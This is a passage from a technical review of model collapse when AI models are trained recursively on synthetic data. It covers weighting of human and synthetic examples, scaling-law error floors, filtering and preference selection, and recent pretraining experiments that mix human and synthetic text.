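Amin, Bie and colleagues had already found the threshold of one half for the mean of almost any distribution in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (January 2026). Turgeman and Tirer describe their own analysis as the first of its kind, but its new parts are the covariance results and the exact condition for human shares that change over time.

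### A test on photographs

Turgeman and Tirer tested their predictions on diffusion models that generated CIFAR-10 pictures. The first model trained on 5,000 photographs. Each of the next eight rounds added 5,000 pictures to the training pool. A fixed fraction of these came from the latest model, and the rest were photographs not used before. Generated pictures and photographs counted equally in training. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) for the ninth model and for a model trained only on the photographs in the ninth model's pool.

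| Synthetic fraction of each new batch | Photographs in the final pool | Trained on the whole pool | Trained on its photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The first model scored 33.8, so the models improved when the batches contained fresh photographs and got worse otherwise. Removing the synthetic pictures would have helped much more at a fraction of 0.75 than at 0.25, as the theory predicts.

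But the experiment doesn't show that the models would converge to the truth. For a fraction of 0.75, the score had fallen to about 27 by the third model and did not improve after that. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible. They ran each condition with only one random seed, although most differences in the table are much larger than the variation they saw between repeated runs.

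### How to weight labelled data

A developer who knows which examples are synthetic can keep them but give them less weight in training. Hengzhi He and colleagues calculated the best weight for a loop that discards each batch of data after training. Their loop represents cases where a developer cannot keep old human data, for example because of privacy laws such as California's.

Suppose that each batch contains equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, and that the model's mean is a weighted average of the two groups' means. If we measure squared errors in units of the human group's error, that group has an error of 1. The synthetic group has its own sampling error of 1 and also inherits the previous model's error. The best weights are inversely proportional to these errors, and with such weights the combined error equals the human weight, w. In the long run the synthetic group's error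 is therefore 1 + w, so

w = (1 + w)/(2 + w), which simplifies to w² + w = 1.

When a training set has equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, the best weight for the human data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For other mixtures, with k human examples per synthetic one, the best weight w solves w² + kw = k.

The next table gives the long-run squared error for three ways of using the same batches, in units of σ²/n, where n is the size of the whole batch.

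| Synthetic fraction | Human examples only | All examples weighted equally | Best weighting | Total weight of human examples in the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 9.6 | 10% |

When half the examples in a batch are synthetic, weighting every example equally is only 8 percent worse than the best weighting, so the golden ratio matters little in practice at that fraction. When 99 percent are synthetic, equal weighting is about five times worse than the best weighting. The human examples then make up 1 percent of the batch but should have about 10 percent of the weight.

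With 100 synthetic examples per round, the expected squared error of the estimated variance becomes infinite if the human data get less than about 1 percent of the weight.

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) extends the result to regressions with more parameters than examples. Such a model can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and the paper analyses the solution with the smallest parameters. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the best weight on the human data is again 0.618 for a broad range of input distributions. For ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters instead of fitting the data perfectly, the best human weight is at least one half in every case the paper analyses. But weighting reduces only the error that comes from noise. The perfect-fit solution also has error because there are too few examples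 to determine all the parameters, and changing the mix of human and synthetic labels does not affect that error.

Turgeman and Tirer object that nobody can perfectly separate human data from AI-generated data. He et al. point to watermarks and detectors as ways to separate them. Both positions are compatible with the mathematics, since the analysis by He et al. assumes reliable labels and the one by Turgeman and Tirer assumes none.

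The weighting analysis also assumes that the developer has to discard old human data. If the developer could keep all of it, the error of a model trained only on human data would keep falling in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training rounds, and the synthetic examples would add nothing. He et al. therefore attribute the remaining error to the limit on keeping data rather than to recursive training itself.

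### When ordinary training gets stuck

Every human example shifts an estimated mean a little, but other kinds of learning may not respond to human examples at all. Amin and colleagues showed this for classifiers that assign one of two labels. Each round adds new examples to a pool that keeps all earlier data. Each new example has the correct human label with probability 1 − α, and otherwise the label that the previous model gave it. The usual training method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the pool.

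Suppose one kind of example is so rare that it is missing from the first training set, so the first model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, a fraction α of such examples that appear later have the wrong label, and the rest have the correct one. The next model learns whichever label is more common. If α is above one half, the wrong label may become permanently more common. The chance that it is more common from the first such example onward, forever, is 2α − 1, or 80 percent for α = 0.9.

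The classifier then stays wrong about this case even though the pool receives an unlimited number of correct labels for it. An estimate of a mean would still converge with the same synthetic fraction, though slowly, because every example affects an average, whereas minority labels don't change the result of a majority vote.

Amin and colleagues also proved that a developer can overcome this problem without knowing the source of any example. In their first method, the developer occasionally releases a model that labels examples at random. For α = 0.9, about 55 percent of the labels in the next round are then correct, which is enough to learn from if later models train only on data from such rounds. The researchers acknowledge that releasing a useless model is unrealistic.

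The second method uses the developer's knowledge of the previous model. If an example's label differs from the one the previous model would have given, the label must have come from a human, and the model got that example wrong. The developer can use these examples to learn where the model tends to be wrong and correct it there. The error then falls roughly as 1/√t, faster than the first method's rate of about 1/t^(1/4).

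Even estimates of a mean can improve without labels, because the developer knows the first batch is entirely human and can give it extra weight. If all later data are synthetic, using only the first batch is better than averaging everything. In *Model Non-Collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) study the same problem for discrete distributions, such as word frequencies, and derive bounds on how accurate any method can be.

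The second method for classifiers makes the strong assumptions that the developer knows or can estimate the synthetic fraction, that computing time is unlimited, and that human labels are always correct. If people also make mistakes, a label that contradicts the model still must have come from a person, but the model may have been right. Text is even harder, because a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, and a human writer who chooses a different one from the model has not corrected an error.

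## Whether synthetic data limits the gains from more data

Developers use scaling laws, which describe how test error falls as the training set grows, to decide how much data to collect or generate. For a model of fixed size, a common form is

L(D) = E + B/D^c,

where L is the test error, D is the amount of data, and E, B and c are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. If c is 1/3, for example, a thousand times as much data cuts the second term to a tenth. The first term, E, is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes.

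Synthetic data could lower c, which makes every further improvement require more data, or raise E, which ends the improvement early. Either change counts as model collapse under the scaling-law definition.

### Where a scaling law comes from

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a very simple learner that Hutter proposed in 2021. Every question the learner faces has one correct answer. It memorizes the answer to each question in its training set and fails on all others, so its test error is the probability that a new question was not in its training set.

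Some questions are much more common than others. The probability of the i-th most common question is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than one. Word frequencies roughly follow this kind of power law. A larger β makes the probabilities fall faster, so the tail of rare questions is thinner.

A question with probability q appears about Tq times in T examples, so the learner has probably met it if q is above 1/T or so. Ignoring constant factors, this is true of the T^(1/β) commonest questions. The questions beyond rank k have a combined probability of about k^(−(β−1)), and setting k to T^(1/β) gives a test error of about

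T^(−(1−1/β)).

This is a scaling law with c = 1 − 1/β and an irreducible loss of zero.

With β = 3/2 and a million examples, the rough formulas give about 10,000 questions covered and a test error of about 1 percent. A full calculation that keeps the constants gives about 14,000 questions and an error of 0.94 percent, so the rough formulas are good enough here.

### A floor for the next model

Suppose this first model now writes the training data for a successor. It never poses a question that it has not met, so the successor cannot learn the questions that make up the missing 1 percent. A billion human examples would bring the error down to 0.1 percent, but a billion examples from the first model leave it at about 1 percent. If the first model learned from T₀ human examples and the second from T synthetic ones, the second model's error is about

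T^(−(1−1/β)) + T₀^(−(1−1/β)).

The second term is the finite-sample loss that also causes drift. Output settings such as top-p can cut the tail further. If they remove everything beyond rank k, the floor is k^(−(β−1)), and adding synthetic data stops helping once T reaches about k^β. A top-p threshold of 0.95, applied to whole questions, would leave a floor of 5 percent even if the first model had been trained on unlimited human data.

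In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, each further generation adds another floor term, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. They suggest that this could eventually pollute the web so badly that learning becomes impossible. But the formula overestimates the error from sampling, because questions that survive the first few rounds are less likely to be lost later. Given the survival chances from the discussion of drift, a replace loop with a million examples per round and β = 3/2 has an error of 1.7 percent after ten synthetic rounds and 3.5 percent after a hundred, while the formula gives about 11 percent and 101 percent. The error in this loop grows only as the cube root of the number of rounds.

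### Thinner tails and slower gains

Sampling at a temperature below one makes the tail of the distribution thinner but does not remove it. It raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, so the exponent β becomes a larger exponent, β′ = β/temperature. A successor trained on T such examples covers about T^(1/β′) questions, so its error falls as T^(−(β−1)/β′). The table assumes β = 3/2 and a generator that has learned the whole human distribution.

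| Temperature | β′ | Error falls as | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | T^(−0.33) | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | T^(−0.30) | 2,200 times as much |
| 0.7 | 2.14 | T^(−0.23) | 19,000 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | T^(−0.17) | 1,000,000 times as much |

There is no floor in this case, but c is smaller. *A Tale of Tails* has the same formula but reverses the direction in several places. It describes a larger β as a longer tail, gives the narrowed data a smaller exponent than the human data, and attributes narrowing to temperatures above one. In this model, though, a temperature slightly above one would speed up learning, because rare questions would come up more often.

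### Divisors and Wikipedia passages

Arithmetic is a good test of the theory because each problem has one correct answer. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The chance that two random numbers have the greatest common divisor k is proportional to 1/k², so β is 2 here. About 61 percent of pairs have the answer 1 and 15 percent have the answer 2, but only 0.006 percent have the answer 100. During training, the model learns new divisors in bursts, which lets researchers count them like skills.

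A model that had seen 300 million examples generated the training data for later models. As those models trained on more of this data, their error stopped falling the way it had with correct data, and they never went through some of the bursts in which models learn new divisors.

They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. The model then read the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the last 32, and the next generation trained only on those 32 tokens. Adding more text from the first synthetic dataset still helped, though less than adding human text did. The second synthetic dataset was much less useful. Every generation used a temperature and a top-p threshold of 0.9, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of these settings from that of finite samples or training errors.

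### How human data end the plateau

If a fraction α of the training set is synthetic and the rest is human, the theory predicts that the error levels off when the set reaches about k^β examples and starts to fall again at about k^β/(1 − α). With k = 10,000, β = 3/2 and 2 percent human data, the plateau lasts from one million examples to 50 million.

Once the mixture contains a million human examples, as many as the first model had, the error is about what the human examples would give on their own, so the synthetic ones make little difference. Synthetic examples help more when human data are scarce. A model trained on only 10,000 human examples has an error of about 4 percent, and adding enough output from the first model lowers this to about 1 percent, because that output reflects what the first model learned from its million examples.

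The divisor experiment showed the predicted plateau and second fall. Replacing a random 2 percent of the synthetic passages with original ones also greatly improved the Llama 2 results, and the error curve began to bend down again. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an image-classification task with a known long tail.

A developer could also buy human data about rare cases only. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that this fully restores the scaling law if the purchased data begin right where the synthetic data end. They call purchases that begin further out in the tail worthless, which is true for the scaling exponent but not for the size of the error. If the synthetic data stop at rank 10,000 and the purchased data begin at rank 20,000, the error floor falls by about 70 percent but does not disappear.

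The second fall in error depends on each question having one correct answer. A learner that has seen a human example of a rare question knows the answer, however many synthetic examples it also sees. For most text, though, a model has to learn how often each continuation occurs. If synthetic text never completes "Our pet is a" with "snake" and human text does so 2 percent of the time, a mixture with 2 percent human data teaches the model a probability of 0.04 percent, however large the mixture is. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem cannot hold in its pure form for such data. The error then cannot fall below a level set by the distance between the mixture and the human distribution.

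### A floor that depends on the synthetic fraction

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, calculated such a floor for linear regression. The human labels follow the true weights w*, while the synthetic labels follow slightly different weights, w* + δ. The difference δ is random, with covariance matrix Δ, and adding more synthetic examples doesn't change it. For independent inputs with variance one, the trace of Δ (tr Δ) is the average squared gap between synthetic and human labels, ignoring noise.

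With unlimited data, least squares settles on a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

(1 − α) · w* + α · (w* + δ) = w* + αδ.

The model is off by αδ, so its average squared error is α² · tr Δ. For a finite training set with n examples, d weights and noise variance σ², and with φ = d/n, the test error is

σ²φ/(1 − φ) + (α² + α(1 − α)φ/(1 − φ)) · tr Δ.

As the number of training examples n grows, every term in the test error vanishes except α² · tr Δ, where α is the fraction of the data that is synthetic and Δ measures how much the synthetic data's labels differ from the real ones. The paper "Strong Model Collapse" calls this collapse "strong" because it occurs even when most of the data are human.

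### What 1 percent of synthetic data does

The paper's main claim is that as little as 1 percent synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that ever larger training sets no longer improve performance. If tr Δ is 1, the error floor is 0.0001 at 1 percent synthetic data and 0.01 at 10 percent. With 100 weights and a noise variance of 1, the ordinary error takes about a million examples to fall to the lower floor and about 10,000 to fall to the higher one.

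The claim is correct in the limit, but the damage at 1 percent is tiny. A mismatch of 1 means very bad synthetic data. If the true weights have a squared length of 1, a model trained only on these labels has the same error as one that always predicts zero. With 1 percent of such data, the error floor is a ten-thousandth of that error. This meets the scaling-law definition of collapse but is hardly a catastrophic increase.

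Better synthetic data can help, but it helps less as the amount of human data grows. Suppose tr Δ is 0.1, with 100 weights and noise variance 1 as before. A developer with 1,000 human examples minimizes the error by adding synthetic examples until they make up about 57 percent of the training set, which lowers the error from 0.111 to 0.079. With 100,000 human examples, the best synthetic fraction is below half a percent, and it lowers the error by only 0.2 percent.

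Giving synthetic examples less weight also lowers the error floor, but the floor disappears only if that weight shrinks to zero. In a test with 10,000 human examples and 100 weights, Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight for the synthetic data was about zero.

The order of training also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies models that are trained on each example once and adjust their weights a little each time, as neural networks do. When synthetic and human examples come in random order, the error has the same α² floor. When all the synthetic examples come first, the floor disappears because the later human examples gradually erase the mismatch. The synthetic data then only provide a starting point, which can be better than starting from nothing if they are good enough.

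### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Dohmatob and colleagues studied the effect of model size using a simplified neural network that has a fixed random first layer and learns only the weights of its last layer. If the synthetic data are close to the human data, larger networks do best. If the mismatch is large, a network of intermediate size can do better, because a larger one reproduces the wrong labels more closely. This tendency can reverse once the network has more learned weights than there are training examples, so model collapse may be less severe in very large networks, though it still occurs.

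The paper's language experiment used GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on synthetic children's stories from a 12-layer model. The larger models had lower test error up to about 10 billion training tokens, but the smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion. This fits the theory, although the largest model, with 204 million parameters, is less than twice the size of the smallest.

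A related experiment mixed these stories with the originals. More synthetic data slowed the fall in test error, but Dohmatob and colleagues only expected a plateau to follow and did not observe one. The originals were also written by a language model, Mixtral, so the experiment compared two kinds of synthetic text.

### Fixed and shrinking mismatches

The same calculation underlies this floor and the finding that a loop with fresh human data can converge to the truth even when most of each batch is synthetic, though the two results seem to conflict. In the earlier temperature example, mixing multiplied the model's expected squared error by α² in each round, apart from new sampling noise. Strong model collapse is the result of one such round, starting from a generator whose squared error is tr Δ.

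If the new model then becomes the generator, the mismatch shrinks from tr Δ to α² · tr Δ, and the next floor is α⁴ · tr Δ. With 10 percent synthetic data (α = 0.1) and an initial mismatch of 1, the floors in successive rounds are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the batches also grow, the noise fades too and the model converges. If the generator never improves, the floor remains at α² · tr Δ.

The web probably contains both kinds of data. New models may write better text than old ones, but the mistakes in a page that a chatbot wrote in 2023 remain as long as the page stays in the training set. An output setting that distorts every generation in the same way also creates a mismatch that does not shrink.

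### Mixtures in large pretraining runs

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how synthetic data would change scaling laws under realistic conditions. Several teams have since trained language models from scratch on mixtures of human and synthetic text. These experiments cover only one round of generating text and training on it. In most of them, the synthetic text came from an existing model that had already been trained on far more text than the new model would see.

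In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters from keywords.

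Models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than models trained on web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same test error as those trained on web text alone five to ten times faster. Training on textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks gave better results than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

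Kang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these results. A law fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the error at 200 billion to within about 0.4 percent. Strong model collapse should raise a mixture's irreducible loss, but every mixture had a lower estimated irreducible loss than web text alone, and the mixture with one third encyclopedic rephrasing had the lowest. However, the irreducible loss is an extrapolation to infinite models and data, so a good fit at 200 billion tokens does not rule out a small floor on the loss that appears only with far more data.

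The theory also assumes that the human training data match the test data, but here they did not. The test set combined Wikipedia with 14 other collections of English text, so unfiltered web pages differed from it too. Rephrasing may have reduced this difference, although the original web pages were closer to the test set in word frequencies than the rephrased text was.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, avoided this problem by testing on held-out web text from the same source as the human training data. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, which they could repeat as often as was useful. Adding up to 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered the test loss from 3.55 to 3.41 (a perplexity of about 35 to 30). The improvement then levelled off. They estimated that matching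 this loss with human data alone would have taken 1.48 times as many tokens. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document raised this figure to 1.80.

This resembles the case in *A Tale of Tails* where human data are scarce and the generator has learned more than the new model. The generator, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was trained on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that knowledge carried over from that training does not explain the whole gain, but they did not test this by training a generator on the same 200 million tokens.

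### How much synthetic text works best

The experiments disagree about the best mixture.

| Study | Model size | Training tokens | Best synthetic fraction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion parameters | 1 to 50 billion | About 30% for encyclopedic rephrasing |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | 1 trillion | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | 1 trillion | About 25% |
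| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 60% to 80% |

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that larger models benefit from more synthetic data. But it tested the 6-billion-parameter model with only 0, 12.5 and 25 percent synthetic data, and 25 percent did best, so the best fraction could be higher still. Kang and colleagues found a slight tendency in the other direction, with larger models doing a little better on one third rephrased text than on two thirds, as the theory of strong model collapse would suggest. Neither study covers a wide enough range of model sizes to settle the question.

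The highest fractions of synthetic data come from Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a study led by the company Hugging Face. They had small models rewrite web pages as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions, then scored models trained on the results on 12 benchmarks instead of measuring test error. Every mix with 10 to 90 percent synthetic data beat the best web-only dataset. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, but scores on some commonsense tests fell. Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from text that resembles the benchmarks' format.

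They also found that some web text was worth keeping in every case. With tutorials, for example, an equal mixture of synthetic and web text scored 14.3 on average, compared with 12.3 for synthetic text alone and 13.8 for the best web-only dataset. With mathematics problems, the mixture scored only 0.1 points higher than synthetic text alone.

### Rephrased text and text from nothing

Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text shows no sign of collapse at foreseeable scales, while textbook mixtures largely behave as the theory predicts. A likely reason is that a rephrased page takes its subject and facts from a human page. A rephrased page about a rare beetle is still about the beetle, even if its wording is more uniform. A model that writes from a keyword has to supply the facts itself, so anything missing from its distribution is also missing from the text.

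Results for Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, are less clear. Niklaus and colleagues found that it gave a score of only 10.3, compared with about 13.5 for two rephrased collections. But in *BeyondWeb*, the company DatologyAI (2025) found that Cosmopedia did about as well as rephrased web pages when 60 percent of the training text came from the web. Its models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, answered 56.6 percent of benchmark questions correctly with web text alone, 58.6 percent with Cosmopedia in the mixture, 58.4 percent with web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and 63.7 percent with the company's own rephrased data. DatologyAI sells data curation and was testing its own product, but the near tie between Cosmopedia and the question-and-answer text does not favour that product.

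DatologyAI also tested the simplest way to extend a dataset, having a model continue existing text. It trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. When the training data was 10 billion tokens of web text repeated twice, accuracy was 45.5 percent. Replacing the repeat with generated continuations raised accuracy to 46.2 percent, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition. Even this small gain may have come from other text the generator was trained on.

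Rephrasing can also make the data less varied. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems and compared 10,000 outputs from each. Alibaba's Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with the same heading, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, all of Qwen 3's outputs had the requested sections, but only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's messier text still scored higher.

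## What filtering and selection do to the loop

Developers seldom train on everything a model produces. They throw out programs that fail to run, keep the answers that raters prefer, or try to remove all synthetic text from a scraped corpus. These are all forms of selection, which keeps some examples more often than others. Selection can bring new information into the loop, which resampling alone cannot do, but it can also narrow the output much faster than drift does.

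### How a check adds information

Synthetic data alone add no information about the world, but checking them can, because the result depends on something outside the model. A proof checker applies the rules of logic. Unit tests run a program on inputs whose correct outputs the programmer knows. A human rater or a stronger model uses knowledge that the generator may lack.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much checking a model's answers could improve accuracy. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, which an ordinary program can calculate. The model's answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of new matrices. They then used beam search to produce 50 candidate answers per matrix. The best candidate was within 1 percent in 60.4 percent of cases, but the candidate that the model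 rated most probable was that close in only 19.2 percent, so the model often produced a good answer but rated another one more probable.

### How good the check must be

In their theory, Feng and colleagues consider a generator that gives examples one of two labels and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the surviving labels matches the best possible classifier if

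p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything backwards if p is above this value, which they call the breakdown point. The condition says that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering.

Suppose 60 of every 100 labels are wrong. Without a filter, the breakdown point is 50 percent, so the new model learns the wrong rule. A filter that keeps 90 percent of the correct labels and 45 percent of the wrong ones leaves 36 correct and 27 wrong. That raises the breakdown point to 67 percent, so even with this poor filter, the new model learns the correct rule.

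The theory assumes that the filter judges each example independently. A real filter may catch most mistakes but miss nearly all the mistakes on one rare kind of question. Its average error rate would still look fine, but the next model would learn wrong answers to those questions.

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues filtered the eigenvalue answers with a checker that kept every good answer and a chosen share of the bad ones. Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million answers did worse than the generator, even though it had 50 times as many examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, when the checker was still letting through about 54 percent of the bad answers.

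This is a looser requirement than the formula gives. About 80 percent of the generator's answers were bad, so under the formula a checker could pass only about a quarter of the bad ones. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues vary, whereas with only two labels all the wrong answers for an example are the same.

When a filter is imperfect, training on more of the examples it selects can make a model worse. In simulations with one such filter, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples outperformed models trained on more. A larger training set averages out random errors but not the filter's systematic errors.

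### Why a stronger model may be a worse judge

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarize news, using an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on. They scored the results by how many words a summary shared with the professional one.

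When synthetic summaries were selected by how closely they matched professional ones, a model trained on the top eighth beat one trained on the professional summaries of every article. But this selection required the professional summaries, the human data that synthetic data is often meant to replace.

The other two checks kept the summaries that a model scored as most likely. When that model was a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, the result was about the same as choosing at random. When the generator scored its own summaries, the new model outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favoured articles that were easy to learn from. The selection could also draw on human-written articles that the generator had never trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve in a closed loop by scoring its own work.

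In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that filters its outputs by its own confidence, with no outside check. They conclude that this can prevent collapse. Such a filter can stop errors from building up, but it can't supply facts that were missing from the original data.

A filter's effect depends on where its standard comes from. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose examples that pull an estimate back toward the truth in every round. The network learns what counts as the truth from examples that a person or another program has labelled as good. If those labels are wrong, the filter pulls the estimate toward the wrong value.

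### Weak help with hard problems

A check is useless for a problem that the model never solves, because there is no correct answer to keep. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, therefore add a second source of answers, which may be very unreliable. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem k times, and a perfect checker looks for a correct answer.
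2. Correct answers go into the training set.
3. Problems without a correct answer go to the outside source, which gets at least a fraction β of them right. Its answers go into the training set unchecked.
4. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

They proved that the share of problems the model answers correctly approaches 100 percent for any β above zero. The outside source solves at least a fraction β of the remaining problems in each round, so at most (1 − β)ᵗ of all the problems remain after t rounds. With β = 0.1, fewer than 5 percent remain after 29 rounds. The model also has to unlearn the wrong answers that came with the right ones, which takes longer. For 7,000 problems, the theorem guarantees that the model reaches 95 percent correct after 58 rounds with about 170 attempts per problem, if the outside answers have a small enough weight.

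The theorem covers only problems in the training set and assumes the model reproduces its training data exactly. Its strongest assumption may be that β stays above zero even as the remaining problems get harder. Amin and colleagues argue that people can keep up because they can correct the model's nearly right answers instead of writing their own from scratch.

Researchers repeatedly trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on its own answers to about 7,000 school mathematics problems. The original model solved 21.9 percent of new problems. After five rounds of training on unfiltered answers, it solved 15.3 percent. Training only on correct answers raised the score to 37.1 percent, about the same as training once on human-written solutions. When the training data also included outside answers to the problems the model had failed, the score rose to 44.6 percent.

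When the outside source answered randomly chosen problems instead of the failures, the score was still 42.0 percent, so most of the last gain did not come from targeting the failures.

### Strong skills and weak skills

An average score can hide that the loop makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. They used a statistical method from educational testing that infers a student's skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model improved on problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, which it handled poorly.

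The remedy, called KITE, has the model write questions about the weak skills and raises the probability of less likely words so that the questions vary more. The model then answers each question several times, and KITE keeps the questions on which plausible answers disagree moderately. If all the answers agree, the question is probably too easy, and if they are scattered, it may be too hard to learn from.

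With Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1 to 72.9 percent, compared with 71.9 percent using human data and 71.5 percent using Self-Instruct, a standard way of generating training questions. These gains are small, and since Self-Instruct also raised the average, its loop had not collapsed by that measure.

A strong outside model checked and corrected the answers for every method. The comparison therefore shows the value of choosing better questions, but not that a model can improve without outside help.

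### When selection follows a preference

People often choose between acceptable outputs by preference, whereas a proof is either valid or not. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop with selection by preference in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model generates several outputs and a user chooses one. The probability of choosing output x is proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) is a number representing how much users like x. The next model trains on the chosen outputs.

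If each choice is among very many outputs, every round multiplies an output's probability by e^r(x) and then rescales. After t rounds,

pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)).

Eventually, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Any remaining variety is among outputs that tie for that reward, and with finite samples, random drift would remove that too.

Suppose two answers start equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 50 rounds the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the other answer falls from 50 percent to 0.7 percent. If users choose between only two outputs at a time, the change is about half as fast, and the odds after 50 rounds are about 13 to 1.

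With 10,000 samples per round, chance alone typically moves each answer's share by only about 3.5 percentage points in 50 rounds, while selection among many outputs moves it by 5 points in two rounds. Larger samples reduce this drift further but don't slow selection.

Even a preference too small for users to notice in a single comparison can decide the outcome in the long run. With 10,000 samples, a standard formula from population genetics gives the better-liked answer a 73 percent chance of eventually replacing the other if the rewards differ by 0.0001, and a more than 99.9 percent chance if they differ by 0.001.

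However, selection mostly helps answers that are already common enough to survive, so it does not reliably save good answers that are rare. If the preferred answer appears once among the 10,000 samples, with the same reward advantage of 0.1, chance still eliminates it in about 82 percent of runs.

Unselected human data can limit the narrowing. Suppose the two answers remain equally common in human data and the rest of each training set consists of chosen outputs. The better-liked answer then settles at about 52 percent if half of each set is human data, 69 percent if a tenth is, and 95 percent if a hundredth is.

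### A remedy in the training objective

Selection also speeds up collapse when it favours typical outputs rather than well-liked ones. *ForTIFAI* simulates a Gaussian loop with 10,000 samples per round, in which biased sampling multiplies the variance by 0.9 each time. The variance halves in under seven rounds, whereas drift alone would take about 6,900.

The paper's remedy for language models, called truncated cross-entropy, is to ignore tokens that the model already predicts confidently, for example with a probability above 0.9. This removes more of the training signal from synthetic text than from human text, and nobody has to label which text is which.

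In *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, Parker (2026) reported in September that *npj Artificial Intelligence* had published a study with this remedy and the same main result, a 2.3-fold gain in tolerance for synthetic data.

The Gaussian example shows how the remedy works. Ignoring examples near the centre leaves a more spread-out set, and this second bias can offset the one toward typical outputs. If sampling multiplies the variance by 0.9, ignoring the central 10 percent of examples restores the original variance almost exactly. A developer has to get the strength of the remedy about right, because if the learner ignores too many examples, the variance grows without limit, as it did with the lowest threshold in the simulation.

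The 2.3 figure comes from a single test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *ForTIFAI* counts how many rounds of rewriting a text can go through before the model scores below 75 percent on questions about it. The model fell below that threshold between the first and second rounds with ordinary training, and after about three rounds with the new objective. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

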